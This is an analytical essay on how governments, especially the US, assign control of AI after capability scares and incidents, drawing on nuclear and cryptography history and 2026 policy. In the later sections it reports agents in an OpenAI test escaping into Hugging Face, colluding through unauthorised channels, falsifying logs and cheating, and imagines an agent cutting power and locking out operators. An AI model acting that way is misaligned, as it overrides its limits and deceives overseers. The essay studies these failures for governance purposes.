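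By contrast, the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, left nuclear power under civilian control. In March 1979 a valve stuck open, the operators misread their instruments, and part of a reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, and nobody is known to have died. President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry, which criticised the plant's owner, the reactor's manufacturer and the federal regulator. Electricity companies kept their reactors, under stricter rules, but built far fewer new ones. They eventually finished 53 of the 129 American reactors that had approval but were not yet running at the time of the accident. The number under construction fell every year from 1980 to 1998.

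These are before-and-after counts, so they can't show how much of the decline the accident caused. American orders for new reactors had already fallen from about forty in 1973 to two in 1978, as growth in electricity demand slowed and building costs rose. A proper estimate would need a comparison group, such as a country where costs rose as much but the public was less alarmed.

The figures for Chernobyl have the same weakness. The explosion in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 killed about thirty plant workers and firefighters within months and spread fallout over much of Europe. Construction began on more than forty reactors worldwide in 1976 and on only a few a year in the 1990s, but much of that fall came before 1986. Countries also responded differently, as Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and their last reactors had closed by 1990, while France continued its programme. The two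 accidents probably prolonged a decline already under way, but neither led Western governments to hand power stations to the armed forces.

COVID-19 led governments to take extraordinary measures even though there was no enemy, mostly on the advice of health officials. A general was chief operating officer of the American vaccine programme, but the health department shared control and private companies made the vaccines. Some politicians blamed China or a Chinese laboratory, and American intelligence agencies investigated the virus's origin but did not agree on it. By then, governments had chosen most of their measures. The American national emergency ended in April 2023.

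Which agencies gained power seems to depend a good deal on whom or what people blamed. Security agencies gained most when people blamed an enemy, while civilian regulators gained when people blamed companies or the technology. However, people usually blame the actual cause, so it is hard to separate the effect of blame from the effect of the cause. Al-Qaeda was an enemy that might attack again, and that danger could have produced the security response however officials described it. Cases in which people first suspected the wrong cause are therefore more informative.

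On 14 August 2003, less than two years after the September 11 attacks, the power failed for about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Many at first suspected terrorism, but the inquiry by the two countries found that power lines in Ohio had touched overgrown trees and a software fault had silenced the alarm meant to warn operators. In 2005 Congress made reliability rules for the grid compulsory, under a civilian energy regulator. Even though the United States was at war, it left the problem to engineers once there was a cause that everyone could understand. The anthrax letters of 2001 are a counterexample. The FBI concluded that an American government scientist had sent them, yet they contributed to years of spending on defence against terrorists.

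Two other differences would draw AI towards the security agencies even if a company was at fault. Governments tend to assign an emergency to whichever body already has the staff and tools for it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks, is far larger than CAISI, the civilian body that tests AI models. Armed forces also want advanced AI for themselves, whereas they had little use for a commercial power station in Pennsylvania.

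### A ten-day power failure

In a hypothetical disaster, an AI agent cuts off electricity to eleven million people in four American states for ten days in January. About 400 die, mainly from cold, carbon monoxide and failed medical equipment at home. The agent gains access to the control-room systems of several utilities, opens circuit breakers in an order that damages large transformers, and disables the software that operators need to restore supply.

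If a foreign state directed the agent, the president could name an attacker. The NSA and the military's Cyber Command would hold the best evidence, because tracing foreign hackers is their work, and they would decide how much of it to show anyone else. The foreign link would make it easier for the president to use emergency economic powers. If the attackers had stolen the model, the laboratory that built it would look like a victim, much as the airlines did in 2001. Officials might ask the laboratory to seal its buildings, obtain clearances for its staff and stop publishing. Within a few months they could control much of what it did, with little opposition from the laboratory or Congress.

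If a careless company had sold the agent to utilities for balancing supply and demand, the response would probably look more like 2003. Energy regulators would lead the inquiry and find that the company had skipped a test that would have revealed the fault. Bereaved families and state attorneys general would sue. Congress would summon the chief executive and might require outside testing before anyone connected an agent to a power grid. The NSA could advise on closing the security hole, but would have no obvious claim to run the company.

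The outcome would be harder to predict if the agent had acted against its developer's instructions. Suppose the developer ran every test that its own engineers and outside experts thought necessary, and told the agent to stay inside one utility's computers. The agent was meant to keep that utility's customers supplied during a cold spell, and it did so by disconnecting neighbouring grids and then locking out the people who tried to reconnect them. No foreign government took part, the case for negligence is weak, and similar agents at every laboratory building them may have the same fault.

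Officials could then order a general halt and give the inquiry to CAISI, or they could describe the agent as a hostile intruder and ask the armed forces to hunt for copies of it. The choice would depend largely on who could explain, in the first week, how the agent had behaved. If only the company and the NSA could interpret its records, the White House would listen to them.

For most of the ten days, nobody would know which of these accounts was true, so the president would have to act on a guess. Investigators would look for foreign hackers early on because such hackers have attacked power grids before. An emergency order signed on the third day could easily remain in force after a report on the sixtieth day blamed the company. Security agencies would therefore have an early advantage whatever the real cause.

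### The scare over Mythos and the June order

The American events of 2026 were either *capability scares*, in which officials learn what a model could do before it has harmed anyone, or *incidents*, in which a system has done something it should not have. The NSA gained its formal role in testing AI after a capability scare.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic at first gave the model to only about 50 organisations. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) says Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber reshaped the administration's approach to AI.

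Officials then argued for months over what to do. An early draft of an executive order would have required companies to submit new models for government review. Under a later draft, the government would have sought 90 days of access. President Trump abandoned that version in May. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, under which companies can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access. Mondaq describes the shorter period as a compromise between national-security and anti-regulation factions.

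*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House order, directs the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting other officials. Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies, and can offer the government access before they release the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance.

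The NSA has to make its assessments whether or not companies want them, but the order gives it no power to demand an unreleased model. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that companies have no way of "opting-out of the NSA oversight", which is true in the case of the assessments. A company might still find it difficult to refuse a request for an unreleased model if it values government contracts or remembers what happened to Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

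The order also narrowed what the government was looking for. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a shift from AI safety to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. Under President Biden's rescinded order, AI safety had included aligning systems with human values. A model that deceived its testers but was poor at hacking would not cross a threshold based on cyber capabilities. This part of the order gives the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, only a consultative role. Yet The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to submit new models to CAISI before the order was signed, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so in 2024. On the day of the order, OpenAI called for compulsory testing by CAISI.

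The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 under export controls came after the order. It also looks more like a response to a capability scare than to an incident, because export controls can apply even if nobody has misused a product.

### The Hugging Face breach and the accord

In July, OpenAI ran an internal test that prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking. Its agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody died, no foreign state was involved, and OpenAI was the obvious party to blame.

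Members of Congress mostly reacted with bills to regulate companies, while the White House kept to the plan it had made in June. It announced on schedule at the start of August that the access framework was complete, but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that officials still had not published it. They had outlined it to a few technology companies, and the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for a copy, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

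This secrecy is hard to justify on security grounds alone. An attacker could learn something from the classified tests, such as which weaknesses the government looks for. It is much less clear what an attacker would gain from knowing how a company applies, how long a review takes or who can appeal.

In mid-September, several heads of AI companies called for slower development. Trump dismissed them and called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). He also suggested he would not sign new rules, because existing powers were enough (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

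Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026).

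Clayton's office coordinates the American intelligence agencies, so his appointment formally put a security official in charge of AI policy. But internal controls, auditors and board committees are tools of financial regulation, and Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. His office also has no general legal power to halt a company's work. Trump may have chosen him for his experience with auditors or because he trusted him. The appointment would matter more if the force later gained staff, access to secret test results or the right to give orders.

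### Outages, a spy scandal and an election

In November Americans had trouble catching flights, sending emails and logging into bank accounts. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reported that federal officials blamed separate technical failures and that lawmakers were sceptical. Many people wondered whether AI had played a part. Trump responded, "It's life". The outages don't count as an AI incident because nobody had shown that AI caused them, but they are an example of how suspicion can spread before investigators have an answer.

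California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The same week, Governor Gavin Newsom presented an 85-page plan that would require companies to disclose losses of control and would examine whether a "kill switch" for rogue models was feasible. These are ordinary political tools, and California was using them without declaring an emergency.

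Washington acted faster against a foreign rival. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. She had worked for a data-centre company already accused of helping China obtain restricted chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department then issued a rule aimed at Chinese developers who rented such chips through data centres abroad, and blacklisted seven Asian companies. Members of both parties also tried to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill. The spy scandal was followed by two binding federal measures in under four weeks, while the Hugging Face breach had produced none in four months. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Commerce already had legal power over exports but no similar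 power over a laboratory's tests. Still, it fits the pattern of governments acting more readily against an enemy.

The midterm elections may change who takes part in the next response. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. A new group of House members from both parties plans to use its contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to quickly establish the cause of any AI incident. If such a group had existed during the invented power failure, Congress would have had a source of information besides the NSA, though some of that information would still have come from intelligence officials.

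### Who could stop a model

The bills and proposals that followed the breach differ most on who could halt a dangerous model. None of those below had become law by the beginning of December.

| Proposal | Who would act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |
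| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | Suspend or restrict work that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, under rules written by Commerce | Review models for 30 to 60 days and recommend changes before deployment |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce, through a federal judge | Block a model that could soon cause mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage |
| Sanders's bill | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Suspend advanced development until safety rules exist |

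The Kill Switch Act would not have covered the breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill applies to systems offered to customers and to incidents outside structured testing, while the breach began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released. The broader FRONTIER Act would make large developers report catastrophic risks from models they use internally and require the largest to hire licensed outside verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). In November, Trahan was reworking the bill to keep stricter state laws in force.

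The American AI Security Act goes furthest in giving intelligence agencies a role. A developer would generally have to adopt the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it without them if the agency missed its deadline. The bill's sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, said that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

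Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, would allow only the Commerce Department to seek a halt and would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic has an obvious interest in that clause after its experience with the Pentagon. But the clause would also limit the conflict of interest that Ball's criticism points to, in which an agency judges models it wants to use.

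Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would give the main role to another civilian body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* summarises her plan, under which the institute would write standards for loss of control, agents that escape from tests, cyberattacks and weapons.

An unsigned proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), mixes the two approaches. It compares AI to nuclear material and deadly pathogens, and would have civilian scientists work with defence and intelligence agencies on a public scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. Independent federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models, much as bank examiners do. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could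 face penalties. AI used in dangerous military missions would have to meet standards modelled on those for weapons, whereas Executive Order 14409 applies no standards to the military's own AI. The proposal uses the language of national security, but it blames companies that put profit ahead of safety and asks for rules and inspections instead of secret powers.

TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports a speech in which the senator said AI threatened humanity's future. He wanted to ban superintelligence permanently and imprison executives who broke the law, and he plans to reintroduce his bill in January. This was a clear securitizing move, but Sanders asked for a civilian department, so a security framing does not by itself decide which agency takes charge.

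### Would other governments respond the same way?

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts on AI that the United States, the European Union and China issued from 2023 to 2025. Their software linked terms that appeared together within a sliding fifteen-word window more often than chance would predict. They then looked for the terms with the most links, those connected to other well-connected terms, and the words closest to "safety".

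European texts centred on the term "high risk" and on procedures for certifying products. "High risk" had links to about 37 per cent of the other terms in its network, and the word most closely associated with safety was "health". American texts centred on "risk" and on areas of use such as education, employment and finance, and linked safety to "robustness" and "reliability". Chinese texts centred on *anquan*, which means both safety and security. The term most closely linked to it was "stability", and the other influential terms concerned AI-generated content and how to label it.

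Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use similar words for different things. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system whose performance companies should improve, and China treats it as part of the infrastructure of social order. If they are right, the same power failure might lead the EU to withdraw a product's certificate and China to tighten its supervision of the company that ran the service, and neither would need a new kind of authority to do so.

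The American finding has less support than the others. A single use of a word falls inside fifteen overlapping windows, and "robustness" appears in exactly fifteen windows of the American texts, so the strongest association probably comes from one sentence. In the European texts, "safety" and "health" share 715 windows. The American documents also include Biden's 2023 order, which Trump has revoked, and all of them are older than Mythos. Executive Order 14409 takes a different approach, in which the NSA judges models by their cyber capabilities. One frightening model seems to have changed official American language within a few months, so the study is a better guide to where each government started than to what it would do after a disaster.

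### Which theory fits

The American events do not fit well with the Copenhagen School's model, in which someone declares a threat, an audience accepts it, and emergency measures follow. In 2026 the most alarming declarations came from company leaders and from Sanders, and Congress had not acted on them by December. The president called the gravest warnings a hoax, but he signed off on a permanent role for the NSA in judging AI models. The Paris School, which looks for securitization in the routines of security professionals, explains this better. So does the forecast of soft nationalization, since government control grew through voluntary access, secret tests and the threat of losing government business, while ownership of the companies did not change.

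The evidence for Futerman's argument is mixed. As his first step predicts, the June order refers to the nation, its adversaries and its "global AI dominance", but never to humanity. But he also expects a national-security framing to make officials treat safety tests as a distraction, and here the national-security faction apparently wanted longer reviews while opponents of regulation wanted shorter ones. Security officials may be cautious about other people's models but less cautious about their own, and the order doesn't test this possibility. It also provides little evidence of whether they would worry as much about a model that deceives its makers as about one that can hack a bank.

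Aschenbrenner was right that officials would act once something frightened them, but by the end of the year the government had not started a project to build superintelligence. He expected one in 2027 or 2028, so it is too early to say he was wrong about that.

Blame explains part of the sequence. Most of the bills that followed the company's breach gave the leading role to civilian agencies, and the spy scandal led to measures against China. But blame doesn't explain why an intelligence chief received the Super Intelligence Force after incidents that involved no foreign enemy. These few events all happened under one president with strong views on regulation, and another administration might have handled them differently.

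### What only a disaster could show

According to Baker Botts, no incident that leading AI companies had disclosed by early November had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Officials could disagree, and a president could dismiss an outage, without serious consequences. A near miss doesn't show how the government would respond to a recoverable disaster, including whether Trump would keep calling the danger a hoax or whether Congress would vote within days for powers it had debated for months.

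A disaster would also test the promise in Executive Order 14409 that the government will not require a licence. A president can revoke that promise without Congress, although compulsory licensing would probably need a new law. Deaths might also make legislators less willing to trust the executive branch if it had been testing models in secret and had missed the dangerous one. If the NSA had cleared the agent that caused the blackout, it would share the blame, and Congress might move testing to a civilian agency.

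None of the 2026 incidents forced officials to choose between stopping a model and using it. After a real attack on the power grid, the armed forces might want to use the most capable hacking model to defend the country, while investigators might want every similar model switched off until they understood the fault. The agency that won that argument would have much more control over AI than any title or voluntary accord gave it in 2026.

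## Does secrecy hide faults and shut out the people who find them?

After a disaster, the NSA would probably test more AI models than it does now and share the results with fewer people. Officials might find a fault and never tell engineers elsewhere who rely on the same design. Or a researcher might object to a programme and lose the clearance needed to see it. These problems need different remedies, because an agency could warn every laboratory about a fault and still get rid of the person who found it. Both problems are well documented in the history of nuclear technology.

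### The green water at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, extracted uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb. The army told most workers nothing about the purpose of their work. William Wilcox, a chemist who arrived in 1943, worked with uranium, codenamed "Tuballoy," under threat of imprisonment, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*.

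The danger was a criticality accident, an unintended nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium-235 atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. In a small amount of uranium most neutrons escape, but above a certain amount, called the critical mass, the reaction keeps itself going. Water greatly lowers the critical mass because it slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more easily. A bare metal sphere becomes critical at about 50 kilograms, but less than one kilogram can be enough in water. The reaction would be far weaker than a bomb, but its radiation could kill people nearby.

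Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and that the Oak Ridge plant would never hold that much in one place, so they assumed it was safe. They didn't know about the effect of water. Feynman, who worked on the bomb project as a young physicist, described how the fault came to light in his memoir *Los Alamos From Below*. Emilio Segrè, a physicist from the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists were designing the bomb, visited Oak Ridge and saw workers wheeling around a large container of green water, which was a uranium solution. They planned to handle the purified material the same way.

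Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had two groups calculate how much uranium the Oak Ridge plant could safely store, and sent Feynman there with the results. Feynman found a danger that Segrè had missed. Workers had stacked boxes of uranium directly opposite each other on both sides of a wall between two rooms. Neutrons can pass through walls, so two rooms that were safe separately could be dangerous together.

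An officer at first refused to let Feynman explain any of this to the Oak Ridge staff. Oppenheimer had expected that and had told Feynman to reply that "Los Alamos cannot accept the responsibility for the safety of the Oak Ridge plant" unless the staff knew how it worked (memoir quoted in Chemjobber, 2013, *Process Wednesday*). The officer thought for a few minutes and agreed. Feynman taught the engineers about neutrons, and they redesigned the plant.

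They needed the explanation as well as a weight limit, because somebody who understood the reason for the limit could recognise a new hazard. The safe weight changes with the shape of the container, the amount of water and the contents of the next room, and no list of rules could cover every arrangement.

Feynman told this story in an entertaining lecture thirty years later, so he may have embellished the dialogue. But *Searching for a response* (2019), a study of his wartime work, also records that Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge to prevent a nuclear accident. Nobody can say how close the plant came to one. Even knowing the physics did not fully protect people. The world's first four criticality accidents (discussed in *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems*, Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) all happened at Los Alamos, among the people who understood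 the danger best, and two of the four accidents killed a physicist.

### What Chernobyl's operators did not know

Nobody at Chernobyl got a visit like Feynman's. The Chernobyl and Leningrad power stations both used the RBMK, a Soviet reactor in which graphite slows the neutrons and water carries away the heat. In most Western reactors, water does both, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. When water boils in an RBMK, the graphite keeps slowing neutrons, but less water is left to absorb them. More steam can therefore speed up the reaction, which produces more heat and more steam.

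On 30 November 1975, operators at Leningrad were raising the power of a reactor after a shutdown when the reaction ran out of control in one part of the core. Fuel melted and radioactivity escaped. INSAG-7, the 1992 report on Chernobyl by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers, concluded that the accident had exposed serious weaknesses in the design but led to very few changes. The staff at Chernobyl didn't know what had happened or why, because the organisations running the two plants exchanged so little information. Leningrad belonged to the secretive ministry that built nuclear weapons, while Chernobyl belonged to the electricity ministry.

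Soviet engineers found another fault in 1983, while starting up an RBMK in Lithuania. Operators stop a reactor by lowering control rods, which absorb neutrons. Each RBMK rod had graphite hanging below it, with water beneath the graphite when the rod was fully raised. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out, so the reaction near the bottom of the core could speed up for the first few seconds. The designers told other plants and said they would make changes, but they hadn't made them at Chernobyl by 1986. According to INSAG-7, many people believed that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never occur.

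Those conditions occurred at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, when the operators had raised nearly all the control rods during a low-power test. Their instructions set a minimum number of rods to keep in the core, but explained it mainly as a way to control how power spread through the reactor. The operators did not know that with too few rods inserted, the emergency stop could itself cause a surge. They pressed the emergency stop button, and the reactor exploded within seconds. INSAG-7 judged that the descending rods may well have been the decisive factor.

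Secrecy also misled foreign experts. Soviet officials told them in August 1986 that the operators' rule-breaking was mostly to blame, and the agency's first report, INSAG-1, largely accepted this. Six years later, with better information, its advisers gave much more weight to the reactor's design. By then a Soviet court had sent the plant's director and two senior engineers to labour camps for ten years.

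Warnings can also get lost in an open industry. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misunderstood their instruments and cut off emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers. None of the information was classified, but his memo got lost in internal correspondence. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake when the same kind of valve stuck open.

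The difference came afterwards, when the American commission of inquiry published its findings within seven months and the electricity companies founded an institute to share operating experience. The institute keeps its assessments of individual plants confidential, which suggests that warnings can reach operators without being made public. Soviet secrecy made it easier to lose a warning and much harder for anyone to discover that it had been lost.

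### Scientists who objected

In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a University of Chicago football field. Arthur Compton, who approved the experiment, knew that a runaway reaction in the middle of the city would be a disaster. He deliberately did not tell the university's president, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Compton later explained that the president could only have said no, and that this would have been the wrong answer. The reactor worked safely, but secrecy had let Compton avoid an objection without answering it.

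Scientists in Chicago objected to how the government planned to use the bomb. In June 1945, a committee led by the physicist James Franck proposed demonstrating it in an uninhabited place before using it on a city. The Franck Report warned that secrecy could not preserve an American monopoly for long, and that an arms race would follow without international control. Four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, considered a demonstration and replied that they could think of none likely to end the war. So the argument got a hearing, but only from a handful of people. A petition to President Truman from about 70 scientists went through army channels, and he apparently never saw it.

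After the war, when they could speak in public, the scientists had more success. The War Department backed a bill that would have let military officers run atomic energy. Scientists lobbied Congress against it, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge.

The same act contained the harshest secrecy rules the United States had applied to a field of science in peacetime. It created a category called *restricted data*, which covered the making of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use for power. All such information was secret until the commission released it, no matter who had discovered it. Passing it on to injure the United States could carry the death penalty. Anyone who wanted access had to let the FBI investigate their character, associations and loyalty. Officials who controlled the information therefore also decided who could remain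 an expert, and a physicist who lost his clearance could lose the right to read his own reports.

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the commission's scientific advisers considered a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the meeting, and all eight members present opposed the programme. They doubted the existing design would work, and thought the programme would divert material from ordinary atomic bombs. They also objected that a weapon of unlimited power would kill mainly civilians. The committee asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement of policy, but the debate stayed secret, and in January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue. That spring the commission made *Scientific American* destroy 3,000 copies of an issue with an article about the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, who said he had used only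 public information.

The episode is weak evidence that secrecy produced a bad decision. The advisers were right about the existing design, but Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a better one in 1951, and Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition. Soviet scientists were already working on their own hydrogen bomb, so American restraint might not have stopped them. Officials had also heard the advisers' case before rejecting it.

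Oppenheimer's case is more troubling. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953 over his past links with Communists, false statements he had made to security officers in 1943, and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board held a closed hearing the following spring, where the commission's lawyer could use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers couldn't read. Two members found him loyal but recommended against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the bomb. The commissioners agreed by four votes to one, with one day left on his contract. The majority cited his character and associations, and said his opinions had played no part. In 2022 the US energy secretary cancelled the decision because the process had been flawed.

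Oppenheimer had lied to security officers, but the commission knew the main facts when it confirmed his clearance in 1947. His lies ended his career as an adviser only after powerful officials had come to resent his advice.

It is hard to tell how many other scientists this frightened into silence. Isidor Rabi, who had joined Fermi in calling the hydrogen bomb evil, succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the advisory committee. Bethe went on advising presidents, and scientists like him helped persuade President Eisenhower to seek a ban on nuclear tests. Officials could use the system to remove a critic without answering his arguments, although they did not expel everyone who disagreed.

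AI researchers could also lose access because of their citizenship, even if they had never disagreed with anyone. American security clearances generally go only to citizens, and many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. If a laboratory required clearances for its safety work, some of the people best able to find faults would have to leave that work immediately.

### What secrecy protects

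Some information about AI faults would help attackers. For example, publishing a way around a model's safeguards before the developer has a fix gives criminals the method. Sharing sensitive data with outside reviewers also creates more places to steal it from. METR (2026), which later helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, disclosed that somebody had stolen one of its API keys, which give access to a company's models. Its investigation found no further compromise, but hackers began a sustained campaign against it in early May.

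Reviewers may also be franker in confidence. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission set up a committee of cleared scientists, chaired by Teller, to judge reactor safety. They objected to a powerful test reactor planned near Chicago, and the commission built it in Idaho instead. A public fight might have made both sides more stubborn. METR also found that closer confidential access improved its conclusions. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) states that METR could put an upper bound on the risk from AI companies' models without the caveats that earlier studies had needed.

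These examples are better evidence for confidential review than for classification. Teller's committee influenced the result because the commissioners were willing to listen. A cleared reviewer whose superiors ignore a warning usually has no lawful way to tell anyone else.

### The dispute over cryptography

From the 1970s, American officials tried to restrict research on cryptography and largely failed. Spies and soldiers had dominated the subject until banks and companies began using computers and needed it too. In 1975 the government published a proposed civilian cipher, the Data Encryption Standard, which IBM had designed with secret advice from the NSA. Stanford researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected that its key was too short. They calculated that a machine costing about $20 million could try every possible key in about a day.

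In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private individual, warned a professional society that publishing cryptography research might break arms export laws. Hellman presented papers at a conference on his students' behalf to protect them from prosecution. The following year, the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventions that involved encryption, then withdrew both within months after protests. By 1981 officials and academics had settled on a voluntary system in which researchers could send papers to the NSA before publication, which did little to slow the field.

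The outsiders were right that the key was too short. In 1998 a civil-liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 and broke the cipher in 56 hours. But they were wrong to suspect the NSA of weakening another part of the cipher. IBM's designers had privately discovered a powerful method of attack in 1974 and strengthened the cipher against it, and they kept the method secret at the NSA's request. Secrecy protected this cipher, but it also left other designers unaware of the attack. When academics rediscovered the method around 1990, they used it to break several of those designers' ciphers.

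A later case shows how a narrow review can miss a fault. In 1993 the government promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting officials listen with a warrant. The chip's cipher was classified, so the government asked five outside experts to examine it in confidence, and they found no weakness. The experts did their work competently, but their review didn't cover the part of the system that let officials listen. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to defeat that part.

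Officials could probably restrict AI research more effectively than they restricted cryptography. Mathematicians could attack a cipher with pencil and paper, but safety researchers need access to the model, and a few companies control the most capable ones. The history of cryptography is therefore evidence that outsiders find faults, but it is weaker evidence that secrecy would fail to keep them out of AI research.

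### What outsiders learned from the Hugging Face breach

The best recent example of outsiders studying a serious AI failure is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. OpenAI did not pay them, but gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

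OpenAI agreed to let the investigators answer seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they worked together. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also couldn't question the model behind about 95 per cent of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either.

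Each visit changed what they knew:

- **The first visit** began with about 80 transcripts of agents' work. More data arrived towards the end, too late for the investigators to reach confident conclusions.
- **The second visit** allowed them to trace messages back to the agents that had written them. They learned that their 285 or so transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the activity.
- **The third visit** brought around 1,200 more transcripts and raised coverage to just over 90 per cent. They also discovered that agents had successfully falsified small parts of the records.

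OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of the scope and terms. For commercial reasons, it limited direct quotations of the models' private reasoning to thirty, while the confidential version had more than a hundred. The investigators could state publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they said it had not, except where noted in the text. They also admitted that they wanted companies to invite outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their judgments about wording and editing.

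One reader of the LessWrong edition of *Brief independent investigation* fairly argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI controlled the investigators' access and could edit the result. Another objected that the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts, although copies of the same model had joined the attack. The investigators said they could not rule out that the model had misled them. Readers could raise both objections only because the investigators had published their terms and methods.

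If officials had classified the inquiry, the public might never have learned that about 700 agents joined the attack. Satter of Reuters reported that nobody had published this figure before, and that OpenAI confirmed it. OpenAI's own report quoted almost none of the agents' reasoning, according to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong. Other developers would also have lost the chance to learn about two problems that any laboratory can check for in its own tests. Agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through a shared store of software packages, and many had received tasks they could not complete in the permitted way, which pushed them to look for ways to cheat.

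Readers also improved the explanation. One said the agents had invented the idea that a grader would check how they reached their answers. Another pointed out that the test's public code included such a check, so the agents had made a reasonable but wrong guess. The difference matters to an engineer trying to prevent the behaviour, and a closed inquiry might not have included anyone who had read the code.

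A classified inquiry could also have had advantages. Government investigators might have compelled OpenAI to hand over the model, its training records and the data from after 13 July. They could also have warned other laboratories privately. However, publicity may have helped the outsiders get better data. After their first visit, they said they would accept an incomplete set of transcripts if they could describe the gaps in public. OpenAI chose that option, but supplied a nearly complete set after seeing what the outsiders planned to say.

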